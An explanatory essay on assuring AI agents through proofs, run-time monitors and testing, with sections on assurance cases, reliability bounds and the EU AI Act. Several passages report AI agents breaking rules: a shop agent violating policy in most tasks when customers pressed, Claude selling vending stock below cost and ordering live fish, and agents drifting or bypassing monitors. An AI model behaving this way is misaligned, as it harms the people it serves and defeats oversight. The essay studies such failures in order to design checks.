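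A security policy can rule out every solution to a task. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents under a strict security policy and reports that success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 points. Seven of the 89 tasks had no solution that complied with the policy. Without those seven, the drop was 2.4 to 13.5 points. A better agent might recover some of the remaining drop, but only the owner can decide whether to relax the policy for the seven tasks.

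### Patterns across many runs

Imagine a lender whose agent decides loan applications under four rules. It must read the applicant's file before deciding. It must reject anyone with a credit score below 600 and approve anyone with 700 or more. Between those scores it may decide either way, as long as it records a permitted reason. Two groups, A and B, each submit 1,000 applications with the same spread of scores:

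| Credit score | Applicants in each group | Approved in group A | Approved in group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 600 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 600–699 | 500 | 400 | 250 |
| 700 or more | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 550 (55%) |

All 2,000 traces satisfy all four rules, so the lender's conformance is 100%. But in the middle band, the agent approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B.

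No rule about single traces can exclude this result without also forbidding decisions the lender wants to allow. If the agent had approved 325 middle-band applicants from each group, the approval rates would be equal, but the same four kinds of trace (approvals and rejections in each group) would still occur. Only their numbers would differ, and a single trace contains no information about how many others are like it.

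Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider gave a general account of this difference in 2008. A trace property P is a set of permitted traces. If T is the set of traces a system can produce, the system satisfies P when every trace in T also belongs to P. Clarkson and Schneider defined a *hyperproperty* H as a set of permitted *sets* of traces, so the system satisfies H when T as a whole is one of those sets:

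> Trace property: T ⊆ P. Hyperproperty: T ∈ H.

A limit on how long any single request may take is a trace property, but a limit on the average time is a hyperproperty, because it depends on many traces together. Dantas and colleagues define safety properties broadly, but their definition still covers only single traces, so it excludes a requirement that approval rates be equal.

An auditor can detect the lender's gap by counting enough decisions. Chance is very unlikely to produce a 15-point difference between groups of 1,000 applicants each, but it often would between groups of 20. Even a real gap doesn't prove unfair treatment, since the files might differ in ways that the credit score doesn't capture.

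A specification can cover part of the problem if the lender treats its whole log as one long trace. A program could then raise an alarm whenever the two approval rates over the last 1,000 decisions differ by more than ten percentage points. Letting the program block the next rejection would be unwise, because one applicant's loan would then depend on how the agent had treated other people.

Even a complete log can't show whether a rejected applicant would have received the loan as a member of the other group. An evaluator can test this by submitting the same application twice, changing only the group or a detail that suggests it, such as a name. The agent's answers may vary randomly between runs, so the evaluator should repeat each pair several times. The lender could also run such a pair before every decision and send the case to a person if the answers differ, at roughly twice the cost.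 Or it could remove the group from everything the model reads. The group itself then can't influence the decision, but the applicant's zip code may still reveal it.

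## How proof and testing are combined in one argument

A proof about the shop's monitor depends on assumptions, and testers can supply evidence for them, for instance by trying to bypass the monitor. They can also check the formal rule against cases the manager has already decided. Together, the proof and these checks support a conclusion about the shop's refunds that neither supports alone.

When a proof covers the monitor's logic, testers also don't need to sample thousands of conversations to look for a gap in it. They can use those runs to test whether the agent tells the truth, judges cases correctly and finishes its work.

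The underlying disagreement is older than language models. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, described two extreme positions on critical software. "Statistical" assessors want reliability claims to rest on inference from realistic testing or operation, while "perfectionists" want convincing signs that the software has no faults. The third view, which combines proof and testing, avoids choosing between these positions, but its supporters have to decide what evidence each claim needs and how to combine the results.

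### Errors of structure and errors of meaning

Rombach and colleagues use a process model to rule out structural errors, such as skipped steps, and guardrails (checks on the AI model's output) to catch semantic ones, such as a corrective plan that misses the root cause. The guardrails will miss some semantic errors, but the process model reduces the kinds of error they have to check for.

The same division applies to the records an auditor reads. Rombach and colleagues want the explanation of each decision to cover why the agent took that step at that point, what evidence it considered, and whether its output met the formal constraints. An auditor can use the log to determine the timing and whether the constraints were met. The only record of what evidence the agent considered is the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match what the model computed. Rombach and colleagues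 therefore want every part of an explanation marked as guaranteed or best effort.

The two kinds of error are not fully separate, because a wrong severity label can prevent a structural rule about notifying the regulator from applying. The design also depends on a company already having formal process models and keeping them up to date. Rombach and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown the design works in practice.

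### Three layers with a contract between them

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a safe agent needs at least three separately certified layers. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 p.m., bring water if a resident needs it, and disturb nobody during rest periods.

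- The *user layer* checks the robot's plan against the request, the policy and ethical rules before the robot observes anything. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- The *operational layer* checks whether the robot is certified to act in the current conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The *functional layer* controls movement as it happens. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

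Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, which means if the layer's assumption holds, the layer delivers its guarantee with some estimated probability. The user layer's guarantee is the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee is the functional layer's assumption.

The argument for three layers has three premises. Someone must authorize the plan before the robot acts, because physical actions are often irreversible. Nobody can certify the conditions until the robot has observed them, or the movement until there is one to check. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a design with fewer stages either leaves something uncertified or contains the three stages implicitly. The second possibility makes the conclusion hard to refute, since they would count a single program that ran three checks at three different times as three layers. Their more useful point is that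 if the stages are hidden inside one program, nobody can measure how well each works.

The premise about authorization fits the robot better than the shop agent. The shop agent's permission to open an order depends on the result of a customer lookup, so nobody can fully authorize its plan before it has observed anything. A refund agent also has no movement to control, so it would have little use for a functional layer.

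To get a figure for the whole system, evaluators multiply conditional probabilities. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 runs and the user layer's guarantee holds in 950 of them. The operational guarantee holds in 94% of those 950, or 893, and the functional guarantee in 96% of those 893, or 857:

> P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both) = 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857

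This formula doesn't assume that the layers fail independently, but evaluators have to estimate each later factor from runs in which the earlier guarantees held. If they know only how often each layer succeeds overall, they can add up the failure rates instead. With failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, at most 23% of runs fail, so at least 77% are safe. With this method, strong layers can't make up for a weak one. If the operational layer's success rate fell from 90% to 75%, the lower bound on safe runs would fall from 77% to 62%, and raising the other two layers to 99% would bring it back only to 73%.

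All of these figures are illustrative, and one formula that Bensalem and colleagues present as a tighter lower bound is actually an upper bound. It starts from the 77% and adds back the rate at which each pair of layers fails together, which counts runs where all three layers fail as if none had. In their example it gives 83.0%, while the exact figure from the same failure rates is 82.6%. A certifier who used it as a minimum would overstate the robot's safety.

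Estimating the probabilities is also an unsolved problem. Each step of a run depends on earlier steps, so standard statistical bounds don't apply directly. Evaluators also have to estimate all the probabilities again when the language model changes. Bensalem and colleagues describe their formulas as a target for certification that isn't yet ready for deployment.

### Agentic Behavior Engineering

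*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) organizes testing, access control and monitoring around one document, the *behavior contract*. The contract lists what the agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must decline to decide because evidence is missing, and it gives each rule a permanent number. All three activities refer to those numbers, so the contract can stay the same when a team replaces the model or rewrites its instructions.

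The method offers no proofs, but they could be applied to the code outside the model that must enforce the limits on the agent's authority. Before each release, testers run every case three to five times. For a safety rule, every attempt at every case must succeed. For an ordinary quality rule, the team might accept a release in which 95% of cases succeed on every attempt. After release, the team classifies every run against the contract. After a failure, it might repair the code, add a test scenario or clarify the contract. If a provider replaces the model, the team treats the change as a new release and repeats the tests.

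Song also requires agents to distinguish missing evidence from evidence that something is absent. In the first of two case studies, a function had to allocate 600 kW of power demand between two data centers. One could supply 400 kW, and the record for the other was missing. A version that used a common programming shortcut read the missing record as zero and reported a 200 kW shortage. The version that followed the contract reported insufficient evidence and named the site whose record was missing. The case study didn't use a language model, but the shop's agent could make the same mistake if it treated a failed lookup as proof that a customer had no orders.

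The second case study is invented to show how the release test works. A team edits the instructions of an agent that approves product reviews, and needless refusals fall from 10 in 20 cases to 3 in 20. The overall score rises, but the agent now publishes 3 of 20 reviews that contain personal data, so the safety requirement blocks the release. Song says the numbers aren't measurements, so the example doesn't show how often the method would prevent such a release or what it would cost.

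An agent that passes 20 different test cases without a failure could still fail on as many as 14% of new ones, by the usual 95% bound. Requiring no failures in testing therefore can't show that the agent will never break the rule. Only the enforcement outside the model could justify that claim.

### An assurance case for the shop

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and discusses its use for frontier AI. In its 2024 sketches of such arguments, Anthropic thought that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's real-world safety was probably infeasible, but it still wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that bounded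 the probability of catastrophe.

For the shop, the top claim might be:

> The agent is acceptable for handling returns and refunds at this shop, with its current model, tools, policy and customers.

The table below divides this into eight claims. The last column shows how far the published tests of Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would support each one.

| Claim | Evidence the shop needs | Evidence from Agent-C's tests |
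| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No released call breaks a formal rule | Proof, with a run-time monitor | Proof and 100% conformance |
| 2. The formal rules match the policy | Review of each clause, tests on decided cases | Partial: the refund rule accepts any gift card |
| 3. Every action reaches the monitor, and the tools and records are sound | Attempted bypasses, fault tests, comparison with the payment provider | None |
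| 4. The person asking is the customer | Impersonation tests | None |
| 5. Customers get what they are entitled to | Benchmark tasks, then monitoring in use | Partial: 80.5% success on ordinary tasks |
| 6. The agent's messages are true | Comparison of conversations with logs | Very little: the benchmark checks only for required figures |
| 7. The agent treats similar customers alike | Audit of many decisions, paired tests | None |
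| 8. Someone renews the evidence after each change | Audit of release records | None |

The top claim needs all eight claims below it, and claims 3, 4, 7 and 8 have no evidence. Kamath and colleagues did not set out to support those four, so this is not a criticism of their study. But a shop that installed Agent-C and relied on the published results would have strong evidence for only one of the eight claims. It also couldn't apply the proof behind claim 1 to its own refunds until it had tested claim 3.

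A success rate of 80.5% might be acceptable if the agent passes the remaining customers to a person, but not if it tells them they have no right to a refund. The shop's owner should set limits for what is acceptable before seeing the results, because it would be tempting afterwards to choose limits that the agent happens to meet.

The case should include monitoring of the agent in use because testers can't anticipate every failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. A similar discovery at the shop should reopen every claim that relied on the old tests.

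OpenAI's September 2026 proposal on safety cases for training would apply this kind of argument to a model that is still changing. The shop can tie its case to one version of the model, but a model in training changes with every update, so test results may soon be out of date. Claims about the model's surroundings, such as that nothing in the training environment can reach the internet, last longer because engineers can check them without predicting what the model will learn. OpenAI had already made some work depend on such safeguards in August, when it kept many workloads involving its Astra models paused until they met stricter security requirements. A missing piece of evidence in an assurance case should likewise be enough to stop the activity that depends on it.

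### A monitor that may be perfect

Few of these claims are certain, so the shop needs a way to combine a probably correct monitor with test results. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) studies systems with two components, called channels. Engineers build channel A in the ordinary way and presume it has faults, so they can claim only that it fails rarely. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analyzed that it could plausibly be perfect. In the basic case, either channel can bring the system to a safe state.

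The shop's agent has a similar structure. Channel A is the language model, which usually follows the rules on its own, and channel B is the monitor. A violation can happen only if the model proposes a forbidden call and the monitor lets it through.

The shop can't simply multiply the two failure rates, because the same unusual request might defeat both. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, restate a solution from the earlier work:

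> P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

This bound assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect monitor fails every time the model does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in about 7% of ordinary shop tasks. If there is a 10% chance that the monitor is imperfect, the probability of a violation in an ordinary run is at most 0.7%. When customers pressed for something forbidden, the model broke a rule in 76% of tasks, so the bound rises to 7.6%.

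No runs will contain a violation if the monitor is perfect, but as many as 70 in every 1,000 could if it isn't, so the 0.7% doesn't mean that seven in every 1,000 will.

### How confidence in a proof strengthens a clean record

Suppose the shop has also run the agent many times without a violation. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines evidence about failure rates with the probability that software is fault-free. A similar but simple calculation shows how much this combination can help.

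Let c be the probability that the shop's rule layer, meaning the monitor and the code that supplies its data, has no fault that could let a violation through. If it does have such a fault, let q be the chance of a violation in each run, and assume the runs are independent. A record of n clean runs can come about in two ways. The layer may be fault-free, with probability c, or it may be faulty and lucky, with probability (1 − c)(1 − q)^n. Therefore:

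> P(n clean runs) = c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^n

The probability of n + m clean runs has the same form. Dividing it by the probability of the first n gives the chance that m more runs will be clean:

> P(m more, given n clean) = [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^n]

Nobody knows q, so a cautious evaluator uses the value that makes this chance smallest. That value is neither large nor tiny, because a faulty layer with a large q would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a tiny q will probably survive the next m runs too.

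For m = n, write x for (1 − q)^n, so that the chance becomes [c + (1 − c)x²] / [c + (1 − c)x]. Setting its derivative to zero gives (1 − c)x² + 2cx − c = 0, whose positive solution is x = √c / (1 + √c). The smallest possible chance is then

> 2√c / (1 + √c).

If c is 0.9 and the shop has had 1,000 clean runs, the probability that its next 1,000 will also be clean is at least about 97.4%, however often a faulty layer would fail. This probability is lowest if a faulty layer would let a violation through about once in 1,400 runs, which would give it nearly an even chance of passing the first 1,000.

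If c is 0, the chance is (1 − q)^n, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so there is no useful lower bound. For example, a layer that fails in 0.3% of runs has a 5% chance of getting through the first 1,000 without a violation. If it does, it still has only a 5% chance of getting through the next 1,000.

For other values of m, the worst case depends only on c and on the number of future runs relative to the test record:

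| Future runs, compared with the test record | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth as many | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| Equally many | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Ten times as many | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| No limit | 50% | 90% | 99% |

Testing helps most when the agent has already been tested on many runs compared with the number of future runs the shop cares about. If the agent will handle far more runs than anyone has tested, the bound approaches c.

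### Where the confidence could come from

The calculation doesn't provide c. A valid proof doesn't justify setting c to 1, because the parser, the payment lookup and the solver may still contain faults. The definition of "fault" also has to match the failures counted in the tests. A monitor that perfectly enforces SOTERIA's refund rule has no fault relative to the formula, but it could still send Mia Garcia's refund to PayPal against the shop's policy.

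The shop could estimate c from the record of similar software. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an unbroken run of n successes, (n + 1)/(n + 2), would give a c of 0.9 after eight fault-free monitors. But nobody can directly observe that a program has no faults. The three verified distributed systems and the compiler discussed earlier all had bugs outside their proofs, although testers found almost none in the verified parts. A c of 0.9 might therefore be reasonable for the monitor's core logic, but it seems high for everything around it.

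Engineers could also base c on the standards they followed. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini, 2014) proposed an experiment to validate a theory in which assessors first decide how confident a standard should make them that software is fault-free, then derive a conservative prediction of failure-free operation. For a new type of monitor, the shop would have to rely mostly on expert judgment, and should repeat the calculation with a lower c to see whether its decision would change.

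### Why changing conditions break the calculation

The formula uses the same q for past and future runs. If fraudsters learn which requests trigger a fault in the monitor, q could jump from one in 10,000 to nearly one. The clean record from testing would then add nothing to the guaranteed minimum, which would fall back to c, the confidence that came from the proof. If c is 0.9, there is still at least a 90% chance that every future run will be clean, because a fault-free monitor also blocks fraudsters' forbidden requests.

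A new language model has much the same effect. It can't introduce a fault into the monitor, but it may be far more likely than the old model to propose calls that a faulty monitor mishandles. The shop therefore has to start a new test record, even though the proof still holds.

A change to the tools or the monitor is worse because it can affect c as well. If a programmer removes the return tool's check on gift cards, a rule layer that used to be adequate can start letting violations through. The shop then has to reassess the layer before it can use either number. City Research Online, a university repository, lists a 2024 paper by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini on using evidence from before a change to predict reliability afterwards, given prior confidence that the system is fault-free. To use such a method, the shop would still have to judge how much the change could have affected.

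### Shared faults, unearned confidence and cost

Critics can object that proof and testing may share a fault. If one manager misreads the refund policy and approves both the formula and the expected test results, the proof will be valid and the tests will pass, but the refunds will still go to the wrong place. Bensalem and colleagues raise the related problem that if several layers use the same language model, one weakness or hostile prompt could disable them all. Using a different model in each layer helps only partly, because leading models share much of their training data.

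How much harm a shared fault does depends on what the layers are for. The care robot is safe only if all three layers succeed, so for given failure rates, fewer runs are unsafe when the failures occur in the same runs. But when one layer exists to catch another's mistakes, as the monitor does, a violation gets through when both fail in the same run. The shop can reduce this danger by asking someone who has never seen the formulas to write the expected test results from the policy. It also helps that the monitor runs without a language model. Neither measure helps if the policy is so unclear that everyone misreads it in the same way.

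A proof about one part of a system can also make people trust the rest too much. A manager who hears that the refund agent is "formally verified" may assume that its messages are true and that it identifies customers correctly. An assurance case counters this by showing the claims that lack evidence next to the one that has a proof. Rombach and colleagues' labels for guaranteed and best-effort explanations have the same purpose. Song applies the idea to what customers see by forbidding an interface from displaying a green "Confirmed" card when the underlying system has reported insufficient evidence. These precautions are sensible, but neither Rombach and colleagues nor Song tested whether they change what people believe.

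The remaining objection is that producing two kinds of evidence costs more than producing one, since the shop has to write specifications and maintain a monitor as well as pay for tests. Some of this work is shared, because a program can use the same specification to block calls and to score finished runs. Song suggests starting with one contract for one important decision, 8 to 20 scenarios, tests of the code around the model, a repeatable test run, and production logs that record the contract version.

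The monitor can also make each test more valuable. If 10,000 test runs are all clean and c is 0.9, the shop has at least a 97.4% chance of another 10,000 clean runs, but if c were 0, the same tests would give no minimum. Rombach and colleagues accept that the extra complexity may not be worthwhile for low-risk processes. If the shop's agent only answered questions about opening hours, a few hundred test conversations might be enough.

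## What evidence regulators accept

The AI Act of 2024 largely determines whether regulators in the European Union will accept a company's proof about its agent in place of a test. The Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents under EU Law*, point out that it doesn't define "agent". An agent counts as high-risk because of what it does, regardless of its design.

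Under one classification, an agent that answers customers and issues refunds mainly has to meet transparency rules and the GDPR, so the shop using it can largely choose its own mix of proofs and tests. The agent becomes high-risk if it is part of decisions about credit or insurance. A lender's agent that approves and rejects loan applications is high-risk, and so is an agent that ranks job applicants. An agent that sorts products with cosmetic faults probably isn't high-risk, because lawmakers have clarified that quality control unrelated to safety doesn't make an AI system a safety component.

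That clarification came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Official Journal of the European Union published in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, partly because technical standards were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as lending and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Some recent papers, including Paul and Nandy's *Governance-as-Code* (2026), still give the old date of August 2, 2026. No authority has yet had to decide whether a proof satisfies any of these duties, so the wording of the law is the main guide for now.

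### Whether a proof can replace the required tests

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The provider is roughly the company that develops a system and sells it or uses it under its own name. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

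The Act doesn't define testing, so the lender's lawyers could argue that a proof is a test of every possible run. If the metric is the share of applicants with scores below 600 whom the agent approves, a proof would show that the share is zero, which meets any threshold.

But the tests must also show that the whole system performs consistently for its purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. The proof covers only the score rule and assumes that the scores are correct. It doesn't show whether the agent reads applicants' income correctly in the middle band, from 600 to 699, where it makes its own decisions. A proof therefore probably can't replace the tests that Article 9 requires, though it could reduce what those tests have to show.

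Another part of the same article gives formal methods firmer support. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and to add controls for the risks they can't eliminate. A monitor that blocks every approval below 600 fits this order of priorities well. As such monitors become cheaper, a lender that only instructs its model to respect the limit may find it harder to argue that a stronger design wasn't feasible.

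For the lender's agent, formal guarantees would affect the Act's main duties roughly like this:

| Duty | Effect of a formal guarantee | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce risks by design (Article 9) | Could satisfy it for a risk that a formal rule captures | The monitor blocks approvals below 600 |
| Test before sale or use (Article 9) | Supports it | Tests must still cover the middle band |
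| Human oversight (Article 14) | Supports it | No rejection goes out without a recorded approval |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Mostly doesn't bear on it | Whether the agent judges applicants correctly |
| Robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Supports it | The score rule holds even if an applicant tries to manipulate the agent |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Supports it as part of the file | The lender still has to assess every requirement |
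| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Supports it | The log shows blocked calls but not loan repayments |
| Reassessment after a substantial modification | Supports it | The proof may survive a change of model |

### Accuracy, oversight and monitoring

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission is also supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. These provisions favor evaluation over proof.

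Legal scholars doubt that the usual metrics suit agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. It lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Claude's failures built up over many actions, so the share of correct outputs would be a poor measure of how well it ran the business. Gardhouse and colleagues think that robustness is closer than accuracy to what matters, but is hard to achieve in practice. A formal rule against selling below cost would have prevented some of the losses, but not the fish order.

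Article 15 gives formal methods a larger role in robustness, since it mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. It also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses. Nannini and colleagues argue that any technical standard for this requirement would have to address how the system's architecture limits an agent's privileges from outside the language model. A run-time monitor is one way to enforce those limits.

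Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Paul and Nandy note that an agent may retrieve documents, score a risk and make a recommendation in under two seconds, which is too fast for anyone to intervene. Their remedy is to sort actions by how much harm they could do:

- Irreversible actions wait until a person approves them.
- Reversible actions of moderate risk go ahead and enter a queue for review within a set time.
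- The agent takes other actions by itself, and people review a random sample.

Engineers could prove that no irreversible action executes without a recorded approval. But Article 14 of the EU AI Act also expects the people overseeing a system to understand its limits and to be aware that they may rely on it too much. If one employee approves 400 of the system's rejections in an hour without reading them, the proof still holds even though the approvals provide no meaningful oversight. Paul and Nandy therefore also compare the queue of pending approvals with the number reviewers can handle.

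After a system goes on the market, the provider must collect data on its performance throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, this data may include the system's interactions with other AI systems. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the lender's duties begin. A run-time monitor would help because it records every blocked call. If the agent tried to approve two forbidden loans in March and 90 in April, something changed, even though no forbidden loan went through. The lender would need other evidence to find errors in the decisions that the rules permit.

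### Who would read the proof

Before a high-risk system can be sold or used, it must undergo an assessment of whether it meets the Act's requirements, called a conformity assessment. For lending, hiring and most other uses in Annex III, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control, which means the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. The lender could produce a proof, judge it adequate and start using the agent before any outsider had read the proof. Authorities can ask for the technical documentation later, and the provider must keep it for ten years.

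The documentation must include test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have signed and dated. There is no corresponding entry for proofs, but a provider could include a proof in the description of the system's design, which must explain the main design choices and the assumptions behind them.

Some systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, including many medical devices, and biometric systems whose provider hasn't fully applied the relevant standards. To avoid a shortage of assessors, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already work under product-safety laws assess high-risk AI in the products those laws cover, for 18 months from July 27, 2026 and under certain conditions. An organization that certifies surgical equipment may have little experience with theorem provers, so a manufacturer that relied on a proof might have to explain it at length. The Commission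 can extend outside assessment to lending, hiring and the other uses that now need only internal control.

### When a change restarts the assessment

A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the first assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through several examples. CERRE is a European research center, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or gave input to the series.

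In one example, the vendor of a hiring tool replaces its language model with a newer one, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such updates. A provider can therefore avoid later work by defining the first assessment broadly.

A formal guarantee could make a broad assessment easier to defend. The EU's general guidance on product rules, which CERRE cites, doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. The lender could therefore argue that a new model doesn't affect the monitor's proof of the 600-point rule, although the lender would still have to retest the middle band. The argument is much weaker if the lender adds a tool, because the tool might provide a way around the monitor.

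In another example, a hospital uses four AI systems, each from a different vendor. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and System C uses that estimate afterwards to decide how sensitive its alarms should be. A's vendor then recalibrates A on data from newer patients, under a plan that the first assessment covered. This probably isn't a substantial modification of A, and C hasn't changed. Yet C may now miss patients who are deteriorating, because its vendor validated it on A's old scores.

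A formal contract between the two systems would help only partly. If C's contract listed the range of scores it accepts, a program could detect any score outside that range. But if A's new scores stayed within the range and a score of 30% now described a sicker group of patients than before, the program would not detect the change. To detect it, someone would have to compare C's alarms with what happened to the patients.

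Lawyers and engineers disagree about gradual changes. Paul and Nandy imagine a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness. Three weeks after its assessment, the owner rebuilds the collection of documents the chatbot consults, and its rate of false statements rises from 4% to 9%. They think this triggers no reassessment, because the model's weights haven't changed. That reading seems too narrow. The definition concerns the effect on compliance, and the European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may matter. CERRE also lists new data sources and revised instructions as changes that could alter a system's risks. Noticing the rise is the harder problem for the owner. Paul and Nandy's software would at least detect that the documents had changed and require a new evaluation.

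Agents may also change their behavior without any update, for instance as they accumulate memories of past conversations. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role. They consider all three assumptions fragile for agents.

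A run-time monitor limits what a drifting agent can do, but it doesn't make the drift traceable. The lender's agent could gradually become harsher toward applicants in the middle band without breaking a rule.

Drift can change which duties apply. CERRE describes a general-purpose assistant that gains the ability to use tools and starts doing work that the Act treats as high-risk, although nobody deployed it for that purpose. The Act doesn't clearly settle who is then responsible. A company could reduce this risk with a simple formal rule, such as denying the assistant access to job applications, but an employee could still paste a résumé into the conversation.

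### The unfinished standards

Harmonized standards could settle many of these doubts. European standards bodies are writing them at the Commission's request to turn the Act's general duties into technical requirements. Companies don't have to use them, but a product that complies with a standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the law's essential requirements, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

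The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, announced the standard's publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives its date of legal effect as October 14, 2026. A quality management system can establish that someone reviews each formal rule and approves each change, but not that the rules are right or that the agent makes good decisions.

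The standards most relevant to proofs and tests are not finished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) records that a draft standard on risk management, which would add detail to Article 9, went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the draft as still under development, along with part of a standard on trustworthiness. The trustworthiness standard is due to cover human oversight in its first part and accuracy and robustness in its second.

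To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that some draft standards could skip the final vote if the consultation went well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would then be addressed only in the next version. So if engineers use the consultation to ask for rules on formal proofs, the first edition may appear without those rules.

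A standard that mentioned only tests wouldn't prohibit proofs, but most companies would probably still run the tests. A company that replaced a required test with a proof would lose the presumption of conformity on that point and would itself have to convince the authorities that its system complied. For a biometric system, it would also have to bring in a notified body.

Even finished standards may leave gaps. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by the Future Society, a policy organization, that predicted the standards would probably not fully address risks from agents. They also note that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

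### Proofs in aircraft software

Aviation already has published rules for when a proof can replace a test. Makers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard with up to 71 objectives, depending on how dangerous a software failure would be. They derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. For the most critical software, they must show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome.

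The DO-333 supplement allows formal analysis to count toward many of these objectives. The analysis can replace reviews of requirements, designs and source code, as well as tests of the compiled program against its detailed requirements. To replace those tests, engineers must either analyze the compiled program itself or show that the compiler preserved what they proved about the source code.

Proofs don't run the code, so engineers need another way to show that their verification has missed nothing. Under DO-333, they must show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the requirements are complete, that data flows only where intended, and that the program contains no unexplained code. They must also state and justify every assumption, and show that their method never reports a false property as true. Airbus had already used proofs in place of unit tests for some avionics software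 under the previous edition of the standard.

DO-333 doesn't allow proofs to replace the tests that show the compiled program works on the target computer, the type of hardware the aircraft will use. These tests check for problems such as missed deadlines, mishandled interrupts and insufficient stack memory, the fault Verdi's proof didn't cover.

### The driverless trains of Paris

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Its builder, Matra Transport, developed the safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers using this method start with an abstract specification, such as a requirement that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They refine it in steps until it is detailed enough to run, and prove at each step that the new version satisfies the previous one. A program then translates the result into Ada, an ordinary programming language.

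Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the B method, reported in 2007 that the project had produced 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proofs. A computer completed about 92% of the proofs automatically, and the rest took roughly seven person-months. The developers dropped unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, for the proved software, but they still tested the complete system, including on the actual line. Abrial reported that neither these tests nor the years of operation since had revealed an error in the proved software.

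That record is impressive, though it comes from the method's inventor. It also doesn't separate the effect of the proofs from the effects of a careful team and a well-understood problem.

The metro's engineers could specify nearly everything the safety software had to do, and they derived the program from that specification. A language model is trained, so nobody can trace its weights back to a list of requirements the way aviation engineers trace code. The metro software also worked in a closed setting, with its own tunnels, trains that reported their positions, and doors along the platform edge, while the lender's agent has to handle whatever an applicant writes. The metro's operator decided when the software changed, but a lender that rents its model may have to switch models when the provider retires it.

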